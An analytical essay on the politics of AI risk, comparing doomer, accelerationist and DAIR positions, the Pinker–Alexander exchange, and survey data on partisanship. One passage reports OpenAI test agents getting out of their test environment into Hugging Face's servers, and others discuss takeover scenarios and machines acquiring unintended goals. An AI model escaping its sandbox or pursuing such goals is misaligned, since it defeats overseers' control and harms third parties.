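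Other critics thought the letter addressed the wrong problems. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), replied with three co-authors that it focused on hypothetical future minds and neglected the workers and communities that AI companies were already harming. They wanted much more regulation but did not want to join a campaign about extinction.

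Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", had begun online the year before. Its name is a play on effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and effort, and that had paid for much of the research on extinction risk. A founder who called himself Beff Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose company is called Extropic. His argument began with thermodynamics:

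1. The universe tends to favour arrangements of matter that are good at capturing and using up energy.
2. Life, markets and intelligence are increasingly good at this.
3. People should therefore help them to grow, and should not try to control the process from above.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because even if the universe has a tendency, people need a further reason to assist it. The argument also gives humans no special place, so if machines replaced everyone and used more energy, that would be a good outcome by its standard. Many people who put "e/acc" beside their names online probably just meant that technology has made life better and that regulators are likely to get in the way.

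Marc Andreessen made that simpler case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, which named Jezos among its "patron saints". He wrote that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. He argued that slowing AI would cost lives it could have saved, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He listed existential risk, the precautionary principle and "tech ethics" among the names for a campaign against technology. This list puts Yudkowsky and Gebru on the same side, although they agree about very little.

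Andreessen's point about lost lives supports speed only if AI is unlikely to cause deaths on a larger scale, which his opponents dispute.

The following month OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. AFP now describes the episode as a coup led by "safety-focused colleagues", and many people at the time saw it as a fight between caution and speed. The evidence for this view is mixed. Some of the directors cared a great deal about the dangers of AI, but the interim chief executive denied that a specific disagreement about safety had caused the dismissal. A law firm hired by OpenAI to investigate blamed a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about safety or "the pace of development". Its report isn't conclusive, because the firm was working for the company Altman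 had returned to run. Still, the board and Altman could have fallen out over his honesty even if they had agreed completely about speed.

### The Paris summit

Governments soon adopted the vocabulary of the two camps. At a British "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, countries including the United States and China acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. France named the successor it held in February 2025 the "AI Action Summit". J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

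About sixty countries signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, but their concerns differed. Vance mainly warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text included too little about national security and how countries would govern AI together. Their shared refusal still made them look like allies in favor of speed. Amodei, who was worried about how fast AI was advancing, called the summit a missed opportunity.

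### Three manifestos compared

By then researchers had begun to study the camps themselves. In a paper presented at AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society, Oldenburg and Papyshev examined "sociotechnical imaginaries", the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for shared visions of the future that institutions adopt and act on. They chose one text for each of three groups and compared what future each text describes, how it portrays society and its values, what role it gives science and technology, and how much power over the outcome it attributes to people.

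| | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Superintelligence with the wrong goals wipes people out | Growing intelligence and energy bring abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, who are free to refuse it |
| Society and values | Survival comes first, and laboratories are not taking the danger seriously | Markets reward builders and benefit everyone, while regulators obstruct them | Communities share in the design, the credit and the pay |
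| Science and technology | May pass out of human hands | Can solve any material problem | Is always political, and sometimes people should not build it |
| Human power over the outcome | Governments have a short time to create an "off switch" | Entrepreneurs will succeed if left free | Organised communities can resist institutions that favour elites |

A single scale from fast to slow is too simple to describe these positions. MIRI and Andreessen both expect AI to remake the world, but disagree about whether people will survive it. DAIR's researchers are more concerned with who decides what gets built, and could oppose a harmful system even if its makers developed it slowly.

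Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy its authors prefer. This uses the word too loosely. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will kill her without antibiotics isn't a determinist, because the doctor thinks the outcome depends on what the patient does. MIRI may be wrong about how dangerous superintelligence is, but it would hardly ask governments for an off switch if it thought nothing could change the outcome. A fairer criticism would be that each group recognises too few remedies.

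Three texts also can't show what most people in each group believe. Manifestos are meant to make bold claims, so a study of them will find the camps further apart and more certain than a study of their members might. Bostrom, for instance, would belong in the first group but does not share MIRI's near-certainty of disaster. The comparison also depends on the two researchers' own reading. The DAIR text is mostly about how to conduct research, so it is hard to compare with Andreessen's call to arms.

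The researchers also see determinism in government policy. They cite President Biden's 2023 order, which used the computing power behind a model to trigger regulation, and President Trump's 2025 order on American leadership in AI. They acknowledge that they have not traced how such ideas reach officials. Trump's order resembles Andreessen's manifesto, but both could reflect the same rivalry with China.

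Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments try policies on a small scale, record the harm that AI actually does, compensate the victims and revise the rules. They point out that nuclear regulators learned this way from accidents such as Three Mile Island. They also raise the objection that an out-of-control superintelligence might leave no second chance, but decline to settle it. MIRI's whole case rests on that objection, so Oldenburg and Papyshev's proposal is more useful for the harms that worry DAIR.

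### Autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reports that he had worked in the industry for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

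Public alarm was already high after AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts roughly one such wave of alarm a year since the pause letter. Sinha objects to words such as "breakout" and "rogue", which suggest a mind with a plan, and thinks utopian hype misleads people in the same way. The warning about language is fair, but the incident was a security problem for Hugging Face regardless of how people described it.

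Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that figures like Hubinger's are given the authority of science without any data behind them. She is right about where the figures come from, and they also get distorted when people repeat them. Shendruk gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which is closer to Coxon's, but Hubinger had written "within the next decade".

Many people attacked Coxon instead of his claims. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI hype for years, found posts in which people lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus defended Coxon but rejected his prediction as fantasy. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that some accounts dismissed the warnings as a paid influence campaign, and responds with much the same accusation, that industry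 insiders and political groups were promoting the backlash.

AFP published its guide on 15 September, in the middle of this. It lists Amodei, Tegmark, Yudkowsky and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as "doomers". Its accelerationists include Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. AFP places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon between the two groups, as companies that talk about safety while continuing to build.

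The guide helps show who argues with whom, but each group contains people who want different things. Amodei runs a company that builds the systems Yudkowsky, in the same group, wants to stop. LeCun is included for his forecast that the existential danger is overblown, while Huang, who is grouped with him, sells the chips. The guide omits Gebru and Marcus.

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking the left-wing technology critic Paris Marx why people who protest against data centres don't work together with activists worried about extinction. The audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products look powerful and draws attention away from ordinary harms. A single "cautious" camp would have to include both Marx and the activists he regards as spreading the companies'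 advertising.

Some people began working on AI safety without taking a side. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He asked Timothy Gowers, an earlier medallist, to advise his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he agreed because he did not know how worried to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows whether mathematicians can cut the risk by that much.

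### Guardrails and an unlikely alliance

President Trump's position changed during the same weeks. On 14 September he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The following week he told the United Nations that whoever won "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, would win outright. On 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

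Trump still wanted America to win the AI race and had not joined the cautious side. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that America opposed robust regulation. In December, Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Trump had earlier called the danger a hoax, but he was now asking companies to pay people to look for it. He seems to have decided that America could adopt some safeguards and still win.

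The accusations against Anthropic produced a stranger alliance. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that people ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists signed a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety published it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its main charge was that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

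Both could sign for different reasons. A safety researcher may think that Anthropic should stop racing. An accelerationist may think that it should stop frightening people, since many accelerationists suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that crush smaller rivals. Both can call the company hypocritical, but they would want it to change in opposite ways.

### Pinker and Alexander

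The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has written several books on human progress, dismissed fears of an AI apocalypse in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter, Alexander answered in October, and Pinker replied at much greater length in November.

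Neither Pinker nor Alexander is conservative about technology in general. Pinker (2026) writes in his first letter, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, that they "agree on almost everything", and most of what they dispute is factual.

Their first factual disagreement is about what intelligence is. Pinker objects to treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

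In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no reason to expect that to happen just below human ability.

Alexander also has the better record of predicting AI progress. In a 2022 exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. GPT-3 sometimes failed to add one trophy to two, for example. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and they did. By October 2026, he writes, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about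 the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander adds that mental abilities tend to rise together in people, in rats and across generations of AI. The evidence from AI is weaker than it looks, because each generation has had more computing power and more data of every kind, which could improve many separate skills at once. But this hardly affects his conclusion, since a machine that surpassed people at every skill separately would be just as formidable.

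Pinker's point about experiments is stronger. A machine that needs the results of a ten-year trial may have to wait ten years, however clever it is. That could slow a takeover and give people time to notice it. But it wouldn't keep machines below human level, since people have to wait for the same trial.

Pinker and Alexander also disagree about what a superior machine would do. Pinker has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and Shermer puts the question to him again in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). Bostrom also separates intelligence from goals, but he argues that a machine could be dangerous because it needs power to achieve some quite different goal. Pinker's argument therefore also depends on engineers succeeding in giving machines goals that are safe to pursue. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary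 of both long letters, reports that Alexander expects machines to acquire goals their builders never intended. Experiments on real systems can help settle whether they do.

Robbins reports another factual dispute, about whether AI will keep depending on people. AI needs chips that people make and electricity that people generate. Pinker regards this dependence as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand these jobs to machines. Both could be right at different times, because the dependence protects people while they run the factories but protects them less with each factory they automate.

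In his November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". They aren't measurements, but anyone who decides that the danger is too small to justify a costly safeguard has also estimated it, even without stating a number.

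Pinker is unfair about the date 2027. He observes that it was only six weeks away and was the year considered most likely when the scenario was written. But in the scenario, AI only overtakes human researchers in 2027. The passage he quotes places the killing three years later.

Fewer of the disagreements are about values. The clearest is over whether people should worry that AI systems suffer. According to Robbins, Pinker calls this concern "depraved", while Alexander compares doubters to the surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. Part of the dispute is factual, since nobody knows whether any AI can feel pain. But two people who agreed that there was a one in a hundred chance could still disagree about how much human welfare to risk to protect AI systems.

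Alexander and Pinker disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. Robbins finds that both call AI dangerous and want it regulated, and that neither wants to ban it now. Alexander would accept a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if research failed to make them safe. Pinker prefers safeguards such as making companies pay for the harm they cause. Much of this difference comes from their forecasts. If Pinker came to believe that a company was about to build a machine that would kill everyone, he would presumably not rely on liability to prevent it.

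Pinker and Alexander also disagree about what a public intellectual owes his critics. Pinker thinks staged debates reward showmanship. Alexander agrees that they are a bad way to find the truth, but he wanted one anyway because he considered Pinker's public writing "dishonorable" and wanted him to answer for it in person.

Alexander is angry mostly about the motives attributed to people who fear AI. He accuses Pinker of saying, or passing on, that they fear it because they are male, that nobody can trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles", and that they are paranoid. Pinker denies calling Alexander names and says he attacked only ideas, which he still considers preposterous.

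That line is harder to draw than he suggests. In a statement Cowen published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker wrote that the people who fear AI share "a bad epistemic habit" of piling one dubious assumption on another. Those people could reasonably take this criticism of their thinking personally, but it is relevant if Pinker can show which assumptions are dubious. Remarks about sex and lifestyle are irrelevant because people who live unconventionally can still be right about AI.

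*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) defends the companies against a different theory of motive. Alexander lists three versions, in which companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to win regulations that shut out competitors. He replies that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10% or more.

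This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere and that the companies did not invent it. Their policy proposals may still be self-interested, since a person can sincerely fear a technology and also favour rules that suit his firm.

Pinker's case makes it harder to explain these positions by loyalty to the industry. Five days before he published his long reply to Alexander, he signed the statement against Anthropic. Tegmark, who had organised the pause letter, signed it too.

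## Do temperament and party explain which side people take?

People often explain opinions about AI by temperament or political party. If temperament decided the matter, someone who disliked driverless cars would usually dislike brain implants and gene editing too, and surveys since 2021 offer some support for such a general attitude to technology. But a person's party is a poor guide to their view of AI.

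### One attitude to technology, or several?

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports a November 2021 survey of 10,260 American adults about six technologies. Three were uses of AI: facial recognition by police, algorithms that look for false information on social media, and driverless cars. The other three were human enhancements: brain chips that speed up thinking, gene editing to protect babies from serious disease, and robotic suits that make manual workers stronger.

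Police facial recognition was the most popular, with 46% calling its widespread use good for society and 27% calling it bad. For driverless cars the figures were 26% and 44%, and for brain chips 13% and 56%.

Attitudes to the six technologies don't all fit a single scale from wary to keen, although the differences above are compatible with one. On such a scale, a group that was keener than another on one technology would be at least as keen on the rest. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* reports that adults under 30 were more likely than those over 64 to welcome driverless cars, but also more likely to think police facial recognition a bad idea. The same was true of people with postgraduate degrees compared with people with a high school education or less. Many of these people were presumably judging the police as well as the technology.

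Those group averages show that a single scale is too simple, though we can't tell from them how often the same person liked several technologies.

Opinion on enhancement was more consistent. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement*, highly religious people were about 15 to 20 points less likely than people with little religious commitment to be excited about each of six possible improvements, including sharper hearing, greater strength and a much longer life. But the purpose of a technology made a bigger difference than religion did. While 77% favoured brain chips that help paralysed people move, 78% would not want a chip to make themselves think faster. And 71% favoured gene editing to treat a patient's existing disease, but 74% opposed using it to make a baby more attractive.

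The best evidence for a general attitude comes from a much larger survey. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories about whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer overall, and among the leading predictors in every place studied.

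That finding explains less than it seems to. Mansell, Beyer and colleagues complain in *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence* that it is circular to explain people's liking for AI by their liking for technology. Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% in the least favourable group to 62.2% in the most favourable. Even if respondents had been split evenly between those two groups, group membership would have accounted for less than 2% of the variation in their answers.

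### Party and the speed of AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. When the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC polled 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said "too fast" and 8% said "too slow" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figures at 63% and 2% in February.

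The table compares the parties' answers in these polls and in others from YouGov (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a Pew survey reproduced in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The last column estimates the share of the variation in answers that party accounts for, treating the two parties as equal in size. That share would be 100% if every Democrat gave one answer and every Republican gave another.

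| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, November 2021 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 31% | 45% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 0.3% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI will affect the country negatively over ten years | 41% | 36% | 0.3% |
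| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 6% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 5% |

The 22-point gap between the parties in the September poll is politically important, but party is still a poor guide to any one person's opinion. Majorities of both parties said "too fast", so that is the best guess at a person's answer whichever party they belong to.

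The gaps between the parties have also changed faster than temperaments do. Between 2021 and 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 20 points among Democrats and by 5 among Republicans. In 2021 Republicans were warier of AI than Democrats, but also more likely to fear that government would regulate too much. For the robotic suits, 67% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats feared this. Like Ruth, the hospital manager, these Republicans gave a "conservative" answer about the value of a technology and a "progressive" one about who should have to justify restraint.

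Which party holds power seems to matter too. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats used to have more confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, but now have less. The arrival of a Republican president in January 2025 is a more likely cause than a change in people's temperaments.

Leaders may also have widened the partisan gap over speed, which was 5 points in YouGov's poll and 22 in AP-NORC's. President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" between the two polls. But the pollsters worded the question differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. Opinions of OpenAI have also become more partisan. Axios (2026) reports that the company's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. For Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the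 Trump administration, the gap was 1 point.

The parties still share several priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agree on both. Republicans care more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, and less about the environment. About four in ten adults trust neither party to handle AI.

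Views of AI differ more by how much people use it than by party. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of heavy users. That 25-point gap is five times as large as the gap between the parties on the same question. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already dislike it may avoid it. Younger adults were more pessimistic than older ones, with 47% of those under 30 expecting a negative effect, compared with 30% of those over 64.

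### Are conservatives warier of AI?

Psychologists who describe political conservatism as a dislike of uncertainty and threat would expect conservatives to be warier of AI. Castelo and Ward tested this in five studies, reported in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

In one study, 400 people recruited through MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rated their social conservatism and their comfort with AI on scales from 0 to 100. More conservative people were less comfortable. After accounting for age, sex, income and education, people one standard deviation more conservative were on average 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI for medical diagnosis and 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars.

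Conservatism on its own accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort, though Castelo and Ward call it a "strong predictor". The effect was larger for driverless cars, where a person one standard deviation more conservative than average would be less comfortable than someone equally far on the liberal side about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Before answering, everyone had read that AI might take people's jobs or "manipulate or hurt humans", which could have affected conservatives more. Later studies left out that warning and still found a link.

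Castelo and Ward expected conservatives to object to AI mainly when mistakes would be serious. They asked 417 people how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from evaluating jokes to diagnosing disease. More conservative people trusted AI less with consequential tasks, but the effect was only 0.04 standard deviations, and there was no clear difference for the other tasks. In another study, of 502 people, conservatives saw more risk in letting AI drive a car but not in letting it recommend music.

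They then tried to persuade 200 self-described conservatives to support AI in healthcare, using an argument based either on purity, tradition and patriotism or on fairness and care. Support was almost identical, at 6.23 and 6.26 respectively. If conservatives' moral values were behind their doubts, appealing to those values might have raised support, but one short text is a weak test of this.

Mansell and colleagues found the opposite relationship in a survey of about 5,400 Toronto residents after the city's 2023 mayoral election. People further to the right were slightly more likely to support AI and to want its use encouraged, with effects of 0.04 and 0.08 standard deviations. They also had the more "conservative" temperament, scoring lower on openness to experience, a trait that describes curiosity and a liking for new things.

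Mansell and colleagues' sample was not representative, and more than half of it had voted for the centre-left Liberal Party. Still, support was higher among Liberal voters than among voters for the left-wing New Democrats or the right-wing populist People's Party, so it did not steadily rise or fall from left to right. Mansell and colleagues suggest that populists on both sides may fear losing their jobs to machines, but they did not test this.

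Later research makes a general rule even less likely. University College Dublin's *Conservatives less accepting of new technology due to traditional morals* (2024) describes conservatives as more resistant to innovations that seem impure or threaten tradition, such as lab-grown meat and AI. But Dolan (2025), in *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds*, reports experiments in which conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept AI's suggestions for films, music and recipes. Both results could be correct, because a program that suggests films like the ones people already enjoy poses little threat to tradition.

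Party differences in behaviour may have little to do with ideology. *The Politics of AI* reports that, in a Gallup panel of American workers, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans frequently used AI in their jobs in early 2026. The gap became statistically insignificant after the researchers accounted for education, and reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries. Democrats were more likely to have jobs in which AI was useful.

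### Feelings and group loyalties

Two psychological theories concern how people judge a technology they know little about. In one, the affect heuristic, Paul Slovic and others proposed that people consult their feelings instead of weighing evidence. Someone who likes nuclear power would judge its benefits high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it would do the reverse. In an experiment published in 2000, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits then rated its risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks.

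If the affect heuristic applies to AI, few people should see both great benefits and great dangers in it, and good news about its benefits should calm fears about its safety. Castelo and Ward's data partly fit this prediction. People who thought AI was risky for a task were much less comfortable with it, and discomfort was several times more strongly linked to perceived risk than to conservatism. But calling AI risky and being uncomfortable with it may be nearly the same response.

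Other evidence gives less support to temperament as an explanation. In Pew's 2021 survey, 45% were equally excited and concerned about AI, although some of them may just have had no strong feelings. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI to help medical research and 6% expected it to help privacy. People clearly distinguish between uses of AI, so one feeling about it can't determine all their judgements.

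Cultural cognition, a theory the legal scholar Dan Kahan developed with colleagues, emphasises group loyalty. It holds that people tend to accept claims about risk that fit the values of those they identify with. Someone who prizes free enterprise may doubt that a factory is dangerous because admitting the danger would justify restrictions on business, while an egalitarian who distrusts big companies may readily believe the factory is dangerous. Kahan's group tested the theory on nanotechnology, which most Americans knew little about. People with different values had similar opinions of it at first, but divided after reading balanced information about its risks and benefits.

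This theory predicts that learning more about AI will make groups disagree more once AI comes to stand for one side's values. Some studies find that values matter. Flanders and Nungsari cite research linking individualism and egalitarianism to views on AI. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divisions in North America.

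However, the party gap in concern closed between 2021 and 2025, while Americans were hearing far more about AI. Kahan could answer that people did not yet associate AI with one side. An egalitarian may worry that it gives rich companies more power, and a religious traditionalist that it demeans what makes humans unique. This is plausible, but the theory can then fit nearly any poll unless someone specifies in advance what AI means to each group. A fair test would be whether the party gap over how fast to develop AI keeps growing now that Trump has made winning the AI race part of his programme.

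### Divisions inside the parties

Each party has leaders on both sides of the debate over AI. We might have expected leaders to split along party lines more than the public does, because politicians' opinions on different issues are usually more consistent with each other than ordinary people's are.

On the right, Trump, Vance, the investor David Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz have favoured light regulation. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected the idea that July by 99 votes to 1. Toscano and Stone (2026) describe a second failed attempt, after which Trump ordered Sacks and the White House science office to draft a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Their report, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank. They accuse Republican leaders of trying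 to "jam" the measure into unrelated bills.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, joined the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal in proposing that developers submit advanced AI for federal evaluation before releasing it. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, is more hostile. The political scientist Dan Zimmer, in *A New Political Compass*, quotes him calling the technology billionaires "super-progressive liberals" and "techno-feudalists" who treat an ordinary person as "a digital serf". Bannon is right that the billionaires are progressive about technology, regardless of their views on taxes.

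Democrats are similarly divided. Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, supported a federal pause on state AI laws, including his own state's. In 2023 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill, strongly backed by the Teamsters union, that would have required human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks. The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson made a broader case for growth in their 2025 book *Abundance*, arguing that liberals had made it too hard to build homes and clean energy. On the other side, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, called in 2025 for a halt to building new data centres, partly because of the threat to jobs.

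Political opponents therefore sometimes agree on restraint. In October 2025, Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

Republican leaders seem further from their own voters on AI than those voters are from Democrats. In an Annenberg survey in the summer of 2026, 58% of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI, and 9% said it had done too much. Republican opposition to local data centres rose from 39% to 54% in four months. Politicians can ignore what most voters want on AI if those voters care more about other issues, but a data centre nearby may make AI matter more to them.

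### Up and down instead of left and right

Zimmer thinks a new axis is replacing left and right. "Up" means overcoming natural limits with technology, and "Down" means living within ecological limits. The terms come from the transhumanist FM-2030, born Fereydoon Esfandiary, whose 1973 manifesto *Up-Wingers* rejected both left and right. FM-2030 used "Down" for everyone who did not share his hopes, while Zimmer uses it only for people who put the health of the whole living planet above human interests.

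Zimmer traces both groups to cybernetics, the study of how systems use information to regulate themselves, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Some of Wiener's successors concluded that life is essentially information processing, which could continue in machines and spread through space. Others saw life as a web of systems that people could easily wreck. Zimmer therefore places effective accelerationists at the far end of Up and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members want people to stop having children, at the far end of Down.

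The axis explains Bannon's quarrel with the billionaires better than left and right can. It also shows why an environmentalist and a traditional socialist might disagree about growth. Nathan Gardels, who edits the magazine that published Zimmer's essay, largely welcomes the idea but rejects the choice between the two ends. In *The Clash Between Technology & Ecology*, he calls technology versus ecology a "false opposition", because AI could help people understand and repair the climate. Zimmer says something similar and hopes for coalitions in the middle.

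A more serious problem for the AI debate is that Zimmer puts the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, on the Up side, near the effective accelerationists. This placement is of little use in debating how fast to build AI, though it is defensible if the question is what humanity should eventually become, since Tegmark, the institute's head, hopes intelligence will spread through the universe. Zimmer also writes that all Up-wingers need to do is keep technological progress going until superintelligence arrives, however much it harms people, and that is plainly not the institute's policy.

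The axis also leaves out most people, because Zimmer applies it only to those who have stopped putting human beings at the centre of politics. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, falls outside it because his worry, that driverless trucks will take his job, is a human-centred one. Other writers, such as the economic commentator James Pethokoukis, use "Up Wing" more loosely for anyone optimistic about growth and technology. Used this way, the term covers far more people, but it is mostly a new name for being progressive about technology and has the same difficulties.

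### How much is left to explain?

Mansell and colleagues' models included ideology or party along with age, sex, education, income, employment, internet use and knowledge of AI. Together these factors explained only 6% to 10% of the variation in support for AI.

Part of the remaining variation comes from people answering inconsistently. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their two answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64. On the usual statistical assumptions, about 64% of the variation in answers reflects lasting differences between people, and the rest comes from changes of mind, passing moods and careless answers. No measure of temperament or party could be expected to predict that part, but party accounts for less than 1% of the total variation, so most of the lasting differences are unexplained too.

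Some of them probably come from opinions that a question about speed can't measure. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI's speed "doesn't really bother me". She also said AI was "wonderful for certain applications" but could make people lazy and weaken their personal connections.

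## Why does the same opposition return with each new technology?

Temperament and party explain little of what people think about AI, and even less of why people in different centuries took such similar positions on different machines. Three other explanations don't depend on anyone's psychology. Decisions about a new technology may have the same structure each time, people may reuse arguments they already know, or the technology may make some people richer at others' expense.

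All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead us to expect different things. If the structure of the decision is responsible, disputes should fade once people know what a technology does and be milder when they can easily undo it. If people are reusing old arguments, those arguments should appear even where they don't fit. If gains and losses matter most, people should change sides when their own stakes change, and paying the losers should reduce their opposition.

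### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, set out the structural explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what is wrong with it. By the time people find out, they have built jobs, investments and habits around it, and change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

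Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a new device gives one user in 10,000 a serious illness each year. If it has 2,000 early users, there is about an 82% chance that none falls ill in the first year, and a single case would look like bad luck. If it has 20 million users, about 2,000 fall ill every year, and doctors will probably notice. But by then factories depend on the device and employers expect people to own one.

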